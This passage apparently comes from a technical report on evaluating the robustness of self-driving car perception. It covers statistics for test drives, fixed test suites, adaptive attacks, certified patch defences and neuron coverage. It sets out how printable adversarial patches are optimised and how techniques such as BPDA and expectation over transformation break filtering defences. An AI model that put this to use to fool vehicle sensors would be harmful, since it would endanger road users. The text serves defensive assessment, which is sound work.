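Feasibility ratings can also rise. Before the 2025 road tests, nobody had demonstrated LiDAR spoofing at 60 km/h, so an analyst could reasonably have rated its feasibility as very low, and the developer might then have accepted the risk without testing it. Published designs reduce the time and expertise that the next attacker needs, so developers should review the ratings whenever important new attacks appear.

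### Thirty runs without a success

Suppose the testers drive the car towards one print 30 times and the car stops every time. If the print works with probability *p* on each approach and the runs are independent, the chance of 30 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which equals 5 percent when *p* is 9.5 percent. The testers can therefore rule out attack success rates above 9.5 percent at 95 percent confidence, but not a rate of 8 percent. For *n* clean runs, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

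| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The stop-sign claim therefore needs 299 runs without a failure. If the car fails once, the testers need 473 runs in total to reach the same bound. At five minutes per run, 299 runs take about 25 hours, and they cover one print at one speed in one kind of light. They may provide less evidence than 299 independent runs if the testers do them all within a few days, with the same car and weather.

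Spreading the runs over many attacks gives little evidence about any one of them. If the testers try 30 different prints once each and none works, the bound of 9.5 percent applies to the average success rate of the 30 prints. Each print, including the most effective one, has been tried only once, and a single failed attempt is compatible with a success rate of up to 95 percent.

Repeating a test reduces the role of luck, but it cannot make up for knowledge or resources the testers lacked. Repeating the original removal attack on the XT32 would only have confirmed that it removes few points. The team had to design a different attack to find the weakness. A test that finds no weakness therefore supports a resilience claim only against attackers with no more skill, time, access or equipment than the testers.

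A successful attack is more informative than a failed one. A single miss in 30 runs refutes the claim that no print can make the car miss a stop sign, but not the claim that the car misses it at most 1 time in 100. A car with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 would fail at least once in 30 runs about 26 percent of the time. The testers should therefore repeat the attack that worked. If the car fails at least twice in ten fresh runs, the 1-in-100 claim is very hard to defend, because a car with that failure rate would do this less than half a percent of the time.

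### What a usable report contains

Testers need to record enough detail for an assessor who was not at the track to work out which claim the results bear on. This includes the exact versions of the sensors, software and map, whether the developer changed any of them during the test, and which outcome the testers counted as a failure. They also need to record the speed, distance, light and weather for every run.

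Failed attacks are as important as successful ones. For each attack, the report should give the number of complete runs as well as the number of camera images or LiDAR scans, along with the results of the same drives without an attack. Without that baseline, a reader could mistake the AT128's 50 percent for the effect of a laser. The testers should also explain why an attack failed, if they know, because a resistant sensor and the lack of a suitable laser can produce the same number.

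The test report has to describe the car, the testers' experience, the hours they spent, what the developer told them and what the scope excluded. The European standard EN 17640, for fixed-time evaluations of IT products, offers a model. According to iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), it defines skill levels for evaluators, gives estimates of the work for each task and standardises the reporting. A developer could use similar categories for a vehicle test, so that an assessor can distinguish two days' work by a novice from two months' work by a specialist team.

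The testers should keep the prints, device settings and raw sensor recordings so that another team or an authority can repeat part of the test. If the developer has repaired the car, the report should separate the results from before and after the repair. For example, if 150 clean runs used the old software and 149 used the new, only the 149 count as runs on the car that customers will drive.

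## Fixed robustness test suites and adaptive attacks

If a second team of penetration testers spent four weeks on the same car, they would probably try different attacks and get different results. A *fixed test suite* avoids this problem by testing every system with the same attacks or altered inputs, chosen without knowledge of which systems they would be used on. An *adaptive attack* is designed against a particular system and its defences, so it has to be developed afresh for each system.

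### What a suite contains and how to score it

*Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a test suite for traffic-sign recognition that BSI and the company LatticeFlow developed. The suite alters photographs from GTSRB, a public collection of German traffic signs, in ways that can happen without an attacker, such as noise, blur, rotation and changes in brightness. It also changes individual pixels and pastes a single sticker onto each sign, varying the sticker's position, size and orientation.

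Their *robustness score* is the share of images that a network labels correctly under every tested alteration of one kind, counting only images that it recognises unaltered. If the suite covers rotations of up to 15 degrees and the network gives a wrong label at 11 degrees, the image counts as a failure. The researchers tested two networks, one trained only on GTSRB and one pre-trained on a large general image collection:

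| Alteration | Self-trained network | Pre-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary accuracy) | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| Random noise | 95.5% | 98.8% |
| Rotation | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Brightness, same change across the image | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| Brightness, different changes across the image | 37.4% | 56.1% |
| One sticker | 33.8% | 27.2% |
| Small change to every pixel | 53.5% | 2.1% |

The pre-trained network did better on noise, rotation and brightness but worse on stickers, which matter most for the stop-sign claim. A developer who tested only noise and weather would have chosen the network that was weaker against stickers. Combining alterations lowered the scores. One network scored 94.7 percent when the sign was shifted and 93.0 percent when it was rescaled, but 85.5 percent when it was both shifted and rescaled, as happens whenever a car approaches a sign. Berghoff and colleagues had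 few resources for training their own networks and expect car makers' networks to do better.

Many suites also include perturbations computed from the network's *gradient*, which shows whether making a given pixel brighter or darker would increase the network's error. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) changes all pixels in one step. *Auto-PGD* takes many small steps and keeps the total change within a limit. Both usually alter the digital image directly, which a person with a printer cannot do, so they measure the network's sensitivity more than its resistance to attacks on the road.

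Tests with patches are closer to the stop-sign claim. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a suite of 94,000 images with 94 types of patch designed to hide people from detectors. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested four networks on photographs, taken from four distances, of a real speed-limit sign with a printed pattern stuck to it. The networks gave the correct label in 6 of 16 cases without the proposed defence and in 12 of 16 with it. But the camera was never more than 4.6 metres from the sign, and a car travelling at 50 km/h could not stop in time if it first recognised a stop sign at that distance.

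Assessors like fixed test suites because they are repeatable. An authority can run the same files itself to check a developer's score or compare two developers' systems. A developer can run the suite overnight on every software release. If one release recognises 9,900 of 10,000 altered images and the next only 9,840, engineers can see which images gave different results. Hardware tests can be standardised too; *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* uses a fixed 13-second protocol with automatic logging. Berghoff and colleagues want standardised test criteria to become compulsory and to cover targeted attacks as well as random disturbances.

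### The optimisation behind a physical patch

To make a printed patch work throughout an approach, the attacker searches for the pattern that causes the largest average error over many simulated views of the sign. For an attacker who would accept any wrong label, the problem is to choose *δ* so as to maximise

E[ *J*( *f*( *x* + *T*(*M*·*δ*) ), *y* ) ] − *λ*‖*M*·*δ*‖ − NPS(*δ*)

The terms are:

- *δ* is the pattern, and *M* is a mask that confines it to the permitted part of the sign.
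- *x* is an image of the sign, drawn from a set that covers different distances, angles and lighting.
- *T* is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of size or colour, that imitates how the printed pattern would look in that image.
- *f* is the recognition network, *y* is the correct label, and *J* is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse.
- E is the average over the sampled images and transformations.
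- ‖*M*·*δ*‖ measures how large the change is, and *λ* sets how heavily to penalise it.
- NPS, the *non-printability score*, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations), a method from 2018, for an attacker who wants the model to output one particular wrong label. The attack searches for a perturbation that minimises the loss measured against that label.

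Averaging the loss over views favours patterns that work in many of them. A pattern that raises the loss by 10 in one view out of 20 adds only 0.5 to the average, whereas a pattern that raises it by 1 in every view adds 1. The patch therefore depends heavily on which views the tester samples. If most are at distances where the car can no longer stop, the patch may be useless against the vehicle, and the developer may conclude that the camera system is robust when the test was badly designed.

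### What the attacker knows

White-box attackers can compute the gradient directly. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume that these attackers also know the defence in full. If the defence makes random choices while it runs, the attackers know how it makes them but not the outcomes.

Black-box attackers can estimate a model's gradient by changing the input slightly and watching how the output changes. Gao did this to a traffic-sign detector, using only its labels and confidence scores, in *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis from about 2023 supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. The detector failed in 27 percent of cases after one round of changes and 61 percent after ten. A rented car is harder to attack this way because its dashboard may show a recognised sign but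 not a confidence score.

In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the pattern on a substitute network. Gao tried the altered images on three other detectors, where they caused more failures than random changes did, but by a much smaller margin than on the original detector. Some attacks need no knowledge of the network. When Gao pasted two patches at random positions on each sign, 20 percent of the results were wrong.

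The attacks in a suite of stored images were computed to fool a particular system. When the suite is used to test a different system, a good score may mean only that the attacks did not transfer. The same is true when developers retrain a network and test it on their own suite, because the patterns were designed to fool the earlier network.

### How an adaptive evaluation proceeds

Suppose a developer adds *bit-depth reduction*, a defence that rounds the colours in each camera image to coarser steps. This may improve the score on the test suite by removing fine details that a patch depends on. An adaptive tester asks whether a different patch would still work despite the filter.

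The tester first reads the defence's description and code, looking for reasons it might fail. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, document this process for thirteen defences, including their first guesses. The tester then includes the defence in the attack objective. In the formula above, *f* becomes the filter and the network together, so the tester searches for patterns that still cause errors after rounding. If the defence also raises an alarm when it detects a patch, the objective must favour patterns that cause an error without triggering it. Tramèr and colleagues recommend keeping the objective simple and making sure that a higher value means a more successful attack.

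A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search for an attack. Athalye and colleagues solved this problem with *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). The tester runs the real filter to get the network's output but computes the gradient as if the filter had left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack, because a rounded image looks much like the original. In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020), 50 rounds of this attack reduced accuracy to below 5 percent for networks that used bit-depth reduction or JPEG compression as a defence.

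If the defence is random, for example because it resizes each image by a random amount, the tester averages the gradient over many random draws. This averaging, known as *expectation over transformation*, is also what makes a patch work from many angles.

The tester must also check that the attack itself is working. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs:

- A single large step succeeds more often than many small ones.
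- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- Random search finds successful changes where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate, or unlimited changes do not bring it to 100 percent.

Any of these suggests that the search is stuck. The low success rate is then weak evidence about the defence, and the tester has to improve the attack and start again.

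### Defences that adaptive attacks have broken

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018. Seven depended on missing or misleading gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly. Four had zero accuracy afterwards, including one that randomly resizes and pads images. *Adversarial training*, in which developers train the network on attacked images, held up better, and one network trained this way still recognised 47 percent of attacked images.

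Almost nobody tested defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly everyone did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then broke all thirteen defences they selected, even though almost all of the developers had tried adaptive attacks. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to fit the new one. An assessor who reads that a system "withstood adaptive attacks" should therefore ask how the testers adapted the attacks to that system.

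*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that no defence yet combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability to large models. Adversarial training works to some extent, but it gets harder as models grow, does not carry over to other kinds of attack and reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

The closest recent counterpart for vehicle perception is a comparison by Zheng and colleagues of defences against patches that hide pedestrians. They measured average precision, which rises when a detector finds more people and raises fewer false alarms. On the fixed suite, the average score was 30.7 percent without a defence and 76.5 percent with the best defence, NutNet. It was 76.1 percent with PAD and 71.6 percent with LGS, which smooths areas with unusually strong texture.

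Attacks designed against the defences produced different results. Smoother patches bypassed LGS fairly easily, while PAD remained largely unaffected. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its large, complex segmentation model, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain. This is a concern because many defences had looked strong for the same reason until better attacks broke them in 2018. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a moving car, and in physical tests it sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them from the image.

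Other recent defences have had less demanding tests. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* leaves testing against adaptive attackers who have access to the network for future work. *AD²* (2026), which detects attacks on the camera images of a simulated self-driving car, assumes the attacker does not know about the detector.

### Eight traffic-sign classifiers in 2024

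Suites can also give misleading results if researchers develop their attacks on unusually weak networks. Research on altered signs has relied heavily on two networks, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, named after the American and German image collections they are usually trained on. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) trained both networks on both collections. They also included a third established sign network, CNN-STN, and five general-purpose image networks.

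They computed two kinds of pattern for each network. The inconspicuous kind was supposed to look like dirt or graffiti, while the visible kind had fewer restrictions. In digital tests, the three sign networks were much easier to fool than the general-purpose ones, and two of the latter, MobileNetv2 and ShuffleNetV2, resisted both kinds. The researchers then printed stop signs for the three sign networks, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them:

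| Network | Training images | Inconspicuous pattern | Visible pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | American | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB-CNN | American | 52.0% | 61.0% |
| CNN-STN | American | 0% | 0% |
| LISA-CNN | German | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | German | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | German | 0% | 100% |

The visible pattern never worked on CNN-STN trained with American images but worked every time when it was trained with German ones, so training data can determine whether the attack works, as with the LiDAR detectors. The digital tests also predicted the physical results poorly. In the digital tests, CNN-STN trained with American images had classified the altered stop sign as a speed limit sign, in one case with 99.99 percent confidence.

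The zeros are also weaker evidence of robustness than they appear, because Pavlitska and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network chose the specific wrong label the attacker wanted. A network that mistook every stop sign for a sign other than the attacker's target would also score zero, although a car using it might not stop.

### YOLOv8 and OpenPilot in 2025

Chen and colleagues tested two more recent models. They set up YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, to detect only stop signs. They used Supercombo, the network in Comma.ai's driver-assistance system OpenPilot, to estimate the distance to the car ahead in recorded videos.

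They attacked both models with random noise, FGSM and Auto-PGD. They also used RP2 against the sign detector and CAP-Attack, which alters the part of the image showing the car ahead, against the distance estimate. For stop signs, the most relevant result is recall, the share of signs that the detector finds:

| Attack | No defence | Median blur | Bit-depth reduction | Random resizing and similar changes | Diffusion model |
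|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 63.1% | 89.9% | 62.6% | 74.6% | 98.0% |
| FGSM | 61.0% | 75.0% | 63.4% | 70.5% | 94.0% |
| Auto-PGD | 89.3% | 94.8% | 88.1% | 89.3% | 99.3% |
| RP2 | 83.8% | 83.6% | 83.8% | 81.3% | 90.0% |

Blurring helped a lot against noise, but neither it nor the other two simple filters improved recall against RP2, the only one of the four attacks designed for printing. The diffusion model, which reconstructs a clean image from the attacked one, did better but took one to two seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres.

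Auto-PGD should be stronger than FGSM, yet it did much less damage, and even random noise did more. This resembles the first warning sign listed by Athalye and colleagues. Auto-PGD may have gotten stuck while optimizing, or the other attacks may have changed the images more. Either way, the 89.3 percent is poor evidence that the detector can withstand a strong gradient-based attack.

On the distance task, Auto-PGD was the most effective attack. When the car ahead was within 20 metres, the network overestimated the distance by 34.5 metres on average. Random resizing and similar changes reduced this error to 5.0 metres, but at 60 to 80 metres they made the network underestimate the distance by 21 metres. A driver-assistance system that acted on such an underestimate might brake unnecessarily.

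Chen and colleagues also tried adversarial training. Training the sign detector only on RP2 images lowered its average precision against FGSM from 72.7 to 40.8 percent. Training on a mixture of all four attacks worked better, with a recall of at least 89 percent against each. But the test used the same four types of attack as the training, and the researchers had computed the images in advance. They report no attacks designed against any of the defences, even though BPDA and averaging over random draws had broken bit-depth reduction and random resizing years earlier. The good results show that the defences can handle these particular images, but do not establish that they are resilient.

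### Tuning to the suite

Developers who know what is in a suite can train on it. Zheng and colleagues retrained several defences on part of their own suite and then tested them on other images. Adyolo, a defence that learns to detect patches, reached 71 to 79 percent average precision against five types of patch from the suite, but only 22 and 38 percent against two types it had not seen in training. Yet retraining raised another defence, SAC, from 4 to 71 percent against one of the unseen types. Someone who saw only the suite scores could not have told which of the two had learned something more general.

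Test suites also go out of date. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) demonstrated an attack using printed patches placed under traffic lights, and its researchers knew of no earlier patch attack on traffic-light detectors. A suite from 2024 would probably have lacked this attack, so a perfect score on it would not have shown that a detector could withstand the patches. Most suites also test one network at a time. Khan and colleagues found that researchers often recommend sensor fusion as a defence without testing whether it works.

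Adaptive attacks avoid much of this because the tester can respond to the developer's defence. They test the stop-sign claim more directly, since a real attacker can also practise on the car. But the result depends heavily on the tester. The developers of the thirteen defences and the team that broke them had access to the same techniques, yet they reached opposite conclusions. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so an authority cannot buy a program that performs them. Two teams' failed attacks are also difficult to compare, because the teams may have tried entirely different things.

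### Using both

A developer can run the suite on every release and commission an adaptive evaluation whenever the network, the camera or a defence changes substantially. Any pattern that succeeds in the adaptive evaluation is added to the suite, so the developer will notice if the weakness returns in a later release. The assessor should keep some of the suite's images secret and replace them regularly, because a developer who gets a score after every attempt can gradually tune the system even to hidden images.

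An assessor can also keep the attack procedure fixed instead of the images. The same optimisation program, with the same number of steps and the same sampled views, computes new patches for each network under test. This is nearly as repeatable as a stored suite, and the patches no longer have to transfer from another network. The method requires white-box access, which developers may be reluctant to give. A new defence can also stop the program from working properly, so the assessor still needs the checks for a stuck search and someone who can repair the attack.

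Adaptive testers can make their work easier to repeat by sharing their code and a record of the ideas that failed. A second team can then spend its time on ideas the first did not try. Tramèr and colleagues published the code for all their attacks.

For the stop-sign claim, the developer would run the 299 test drives with the most effective pattern from the adaptive evaluation. The developer should also compare the suite score with the adaptive testers' success rate over time. If the suite score rises with each release while adaptive testers succeed just as often, the developer is probably tuning the system to the suite.

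## Mathematical guarantees against adversarial patches

For a particular image, a *certified defence* provides a *certificate*, a proof that no patch up to a given size, anywhere in the image, can change the output. Testing alone cannot prove this, because testers may miss a working patch that later testers find.

The proof assumes an attacker who controls every pixel inside one region, usually a square, and none outside it. The attacker may know everything about the network and the defence, and may use colours that no printer could reproduce. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the system labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. An attacker of this kind cannot reduce accuracy on the test set below this figure. Testing with a particular attack gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack may reduce accuracy further.

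### Two rounds of masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a certified defence that works with any image classifier. The defence masks different parts of the image and compares the classifier's predictions on the masked copies. If a mask hides the whole patch, the attacker cannot influence the prediction for that copy. Because the patch's location is unknown, the set of masks must include at least one that hides the patch completely, wherever the attacker puts it.

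Along one axis of the image, masks that are *m* pixels wide and start every *s* pixels can hide any patch up to *p* = *m* − *s* + 1 pixels wide. If the first mask starts at pixel 0, a patch of width *p* extends past its right edge only if the patch starts at pixel *m* − *p* + 1 = *s* or later, and the second mask starts at pixel *s*. For a 224 × 224 image and a 32 × 32 patch (2 percent of the area), six masks per axis must each be 64 pixels wide. The full set has 36 masks, each with four times the area of the patch.

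In the first round, the classifier labels 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask. If the image has no patch, the copies usually all get the same label, and the system returns it. If the image shows a stop sign with a patch on it, 34 copies might get the label "speed limit 50", the one whose mask hides the patch "stop", and another "yield", so a majority vote would choose the wrong label.

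In the second round, the system takes each copy whose label disagrees with the majority and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If the label never changes, the system returns it. Otherwise, it moves on to the next copy. If every minority label changes under some mask, the system returns the majority label. In the example, the "stop" label never changes because the first mask already hides the patch. The system rejects "yield" because one of the second masks hides the patch and the label changes to "stop".

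The proof needs one condition, which the developer checks in advance on the untouched image: the classifier must give the correct label under every pair of masks, including each mask on its own. With 36 masks, this means 666 checks. If they all succeed, the system returns the correct label for every patch that the masks can hide, whichever way the procedure ends:

- **All copies agree in the first round.** One of the masks hides the patch, so that copy has the correct label. The label on which all copies agree must therefore be correct.
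- **A minority label survives the second round.** Whatever the first mask hid, one of the second masks hides the patch and produces the correct label. A wrong label would therefore have changed.
- **The system falls back on the majority label.** If that label were wrong, the copy whose mask hides the patch would be in the minority. It would have survived the second round, and the system would already have returned its label.

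If any of the 666 checks fails, the image gets no certificate. The proof then cannot rule out a successful attack, though one may not exist.

### The cost in accuracy and time

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, PatchCleanser's best version had a certified accuracy of 62.1 percent against a patch covering 2 percent of the image. The best earlier defence had reached 26.0 percent. On images without a patch, PatchCleanser's accuracy was 83.9 percent, compared with 84.8 percent for the same classifier without the defence.

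The computation took 672 milliseconds per image on one graphics card of the time, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 9 metres. A setting with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3 percent because fewer masks must be larger and hide more of the object. An attacker can also slow the defence down with a patch that makes the copies disagree. This triggers the second round, which can require up to 666 classifications instead of 36. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the classifications in parallel on several cards, or defending only some of the frames in a video.

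### Certified classification in 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 75.5 percent on ImageNet against a 2 percent patch, using only one round of masks. This is the highest recent figure for ImageNet, but the paper's four theorems concern whether the masks hide every possible patch often enough. They do not show that the vote then returns the correct label.

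The vote can return the wrong label even when every copy without the patch is classified correctly. In the main experiments, six masks each hide the patch completely. If one label appears exactly six times, the system returns it; otherwise it returns the majority label. If the six copies without the patch get "stop", a seventh copy with part of the patch also gets "stop", and all the others get "50", then "stop" appears seven times and the system returns "50". An assessor should not accept 75.5 percent as a proven bound until someone closes this gap.

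Traffic signs are harder to certify than ImageNet photographs because a small symbol often distinguishes one sign from another. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to 2,000 German traffic-sign images, with a patch covering 2.4 percent of each. One normally trained network misclassified about 3 percent of images when a mask covered the edge, but 50 to 59 percent when it covered the centre. Speed limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits, and none of the 651 speed-limit images got a certificate.

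The researchers then trained the networks on images with pairs of masks already on them, often over the centre. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) had earlier trained classifiers on the masks that caused the largest errors. The new training made a large difference for ResNet-50, the better of the two sign networks:

| Measure | Normal training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on untouched images, no defence | 99.2% | 97.9% |
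| Accuracy on untouched images, with defence | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Accuracy on patched images, with defence | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| Certified accuracy | 4.8% | 60.0% |

The 85.7 percent is not a guarantee, because Saxena and colleagues computed the patches against the undefended network and placed them at random. Against the most effective patches, accuracy on these images must lie between 60.0 and 85.7 percent. The defence also raises the error rate on untouched signs, from 0.8 percent for the undefended network to 6.3 percent. A stop sign may be easier to certify than a speed limit sign, since its eight-sided outline stays partly visible under a mask, but the study gives no separate figure for stop signs.

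### Certificates for images that already contain a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate applies to an untouched image with a known label. A car has only its camera image, which may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that the usual check cannot certify such an image if the patch fools the classifier. One of the masks hides the patch and restores the original label, which differs from the label the classifier gives the whole image, so the check fails. The defence may still return the correct label, but the car cannot determine whether the guarantee applies.

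MRCert avoids this problem by using up to four masks at once. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with adversarial patches. When the patches were 32 pixels wide, MRCert correctly labelled and certified 24.8 percent of the patched images that the unprotected classifier got wrong. *PatchCURE*, a masking defence from 2023, did so for none. But MRCert took 34 hours to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or about 2.4 seconds each, and a car at 50 km/h travels 34 metres in that time. The certificate also shows only that the patch did not change the label, so if the classifier would have misread the clean sign, the wrong label can still be certified.

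Some methods guarantee an alarm instead of a correct label, which is easier to prove. One of these, Minority Reports, had a certified accuracy of 74.3 percent on ImageNet in the PatchCleanser experiments. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended such guarantees to images whose masked copies get different labels. An alarm could prompt a car to slow down near an unreadable sign, but an attacker could then use patches to trigger alarms and hold up traffic.

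### Certified object detection

All of these classifiers label a whole image. In a car, a detector first has to find the sign in a much larger camera image, and a guarantee for the classifier does not help if the detector misses the sign.

*DetectorGuard* (2021) offered the first certificate against patches that hide objects from a detector, guaranteeing that the system either detects the object or raises an alert. The guarantee covered only about 30 percent of the objects in one public dataset and 10 percent in another, even when the patch was small and far from the object. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) raised certified recall, the share of objects with a guarantee, by roughly 10 to 40 percentage points. It splits the image along horizontal and vertical lines, one at a time, and runs the detector on each part separately. If a line does not cross the patch, one of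 the two parts contains no patch, and the detector may recognise the object from what is visible there.

The method works poorly for a small, distant sign with a sticker on it. Thirty evenly spaced vertical lines across an image 1,920 pixels wide leave gaps of about 62 pixels. If the sign fits between two neighbouring lines in both directions, no line separates the sticker from the rest of the sign, so the method cannot certify it. The guarantee also covers only whether the detected box has the right label and includes a set share of the object. The box may be much too large, and the detector may report false signs elsewhere in the image.

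Progress since then has been hard to measure. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to classifiers that list every kind of object in an image but not their positions. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision* (2025) claims better provable robustness for a detector, but reports it as "top-1" accuracy, a measure designed for classifiers, so the result is not evidence that the detector will draw a box around a particular stop sign.

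### What the certificates leave out on the road

A square patch covering 2.4 percent of a square image is about 16 percent as wide as the image, or about 12 centimetres on a 75-centimetre-wide stop sign that fills the image. The guarantee would not cover a sticker the size of an A4 sheet. Larger masks can hide larger stickers, but PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet fell to 46.1 percent for a patch covering 8 percent of the image and 20.5 percent for one covering a quarter. Masking cannot give any guarantee if the attacker covers or replaces the whole sign, because a mask that hides the attacker's print also hides the sign.

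Two small patches can be harder to defend against than one large patch of the same total area. On 500 ImageNet photographs, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 63.2 percent against one patch covering 2 percent of the image and 45.8 percent against two covering 1 percent each. With 36 basic masks, a proof for two patches must cover every combination of up to four masks, which raises the number of checks from 666 for one patch to 66,711. Zhou and colleagues report that *PatchCURE* and another leading defence could not certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels, each less than 5 percent of the image.

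Real cameras also blur the boundary between the patch and the rest of the image. The smaller of the two sign networks takes images of 32 by 32 pixels and has a guarantee for patches up to 5 pixels wide. A sticker that appears exactly 5 pixels wide will usually straddle the pixel grid and affect a width of 6 pixels, which the guarantee does not cover. Sharpening and image compression can spread its effect further. The developer therefore needs to certify a patch somewhat larger than the sticker in the claim.

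Distance affects classifiers and detectors differently. If the software crops the sign and enlarges it to a standard size for the classifier, a sticker covers about the same share of the picture at 40 metres as at 10. A detector processes the full camera image, where the sticker's area grows sixteenfold as the vehicle approaches from 40 metres to 10, so a sticker within the certified size limit at 40 metres may exceed it at 10. In both cases, every new frame needs its own certificate.

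Attacks with light can change the whole image, and LiDAR attacks do not involve the camera at all, so a patch certificate covers neither.

Certified accuracy is measured on a sample of images, and Xiang and colleagues state that they do not aim to guarantee correctness for "individual images in the wild". A developer can use a certified accuracy of 60 percent as an estimate for similar images, but an attacker can look for a sign whose position or lighting puts it among the 40 percent without a guarantee.

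### Certifying approaches to a stop sign

For the stop-sign claim, suppose again that the car's tracker needs four consecutive detections before the braking point. The developer could record approaches to untouched signs and try to certify the last four images of each approach. If all four are certified, no single sticker of the certified size could have changed the classifier's answer in any of them.

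A certificate covers every sticker design of that size, whereas 299 successful test drives cover only the sticker that was printed. If the developer recorded 299 independent approaches and all four images were certified each time, the share of such approaches vulnerable to a sticker of that size would be below 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The recordings would have to include the places and lighting that an attacker would choose.

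Current methods are far from this result. If 60 percent of images are certified at each of the four points, at most 60 percent of approaches can have all four images certified. At least 40 percent of approaches would have no guarantee, while the claim allows failures in fewer than 1 percent. A car that remembers detected signs might need only one certified image per approach, which would be easier to achieve.

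Even a perfect score would prove only part of the sub-claim that the camera system recognises the sign in time. The developer would still need evidence about posters, multiple stickers, a second sign beside the first and the detector that finds the sign, as well as the map, the planner and the brakes. But where the certificates hold, testers could skip small single stickers and use their track time for larger prints and combinations.

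## Coverage metrics for adversarial testing

Where no certificate applies, there are far more combinations of prints, positions and lighting conditions than testers can try. A *coverage metric* measures how much of a defined space their tests have exercised. The space can be the network's internal states, the driving conditions or a catalogue of known threats. Tests can cover all of one space and very little of another, so a developer who reports "95 percent coverage" has to say which space the figure refers to.

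### Neuron coverage

Software engineers often measure the share of a program's statements that their tests have run, because a bug in a statement that never runs will go unnoticed. This is little use for a neural network, which runs the same code for almost every image. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input usually ran 100 percent of the code but activated fewer than 10 percent of the *neurons*, the small units that each compute a number and pass it on. They proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that the tests activate:

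NC(*T*) = |{ *n* ∈ *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* ∈ *T* }| / |*N*|

*N* is the set of neurons, *T* the set of test inputs, out(*n*, *x*) the output of neuron *n* for input *x*, and *t* a threshold. In the paper's example of a network with eight neurons, a picture of a red car activates five, so coverage is 5/8, or 62.5 percent. A second picture that activates two of the other three would raise coverage to 87.5 percent. The paper's formula counts a neuron only if every input activates it, but this seems to be a mistake. The paper's text counts neurons that at least one input activates, and *RobOT* (2021) defines the metric that way.

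The activation threshold has a large effect on measured neuron coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, scaled neuron outputs to between 0 and 1 and measured the coverage that ordinary images achieved on eight networks. Average coverage was 85.6 percent with a threshold of 0 and 1.2 percent with a threshold of 0.75. High coverage can also be easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all neurons.

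### Does higher neuron coverage find more faults?

Pei and colleagues used coverage to generate tests. Their program takes an image on which several networks agree and changes it until one network's output differs from the others', while also trying to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. It found thousands of errors. In one case, darkening a road scene made a steering network turn right, into a guardrail, instead of left.

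These errors are weak evidence for neuron coverage, because the program was also searching for disagreements directly. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) raised this objection to such metrics in general. It reported a preliminary exploration in which adversarial examples were spread throughout a finely divided space of neuron outputs, while natural images were sparse. It concluded that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the search for adversarial examples.

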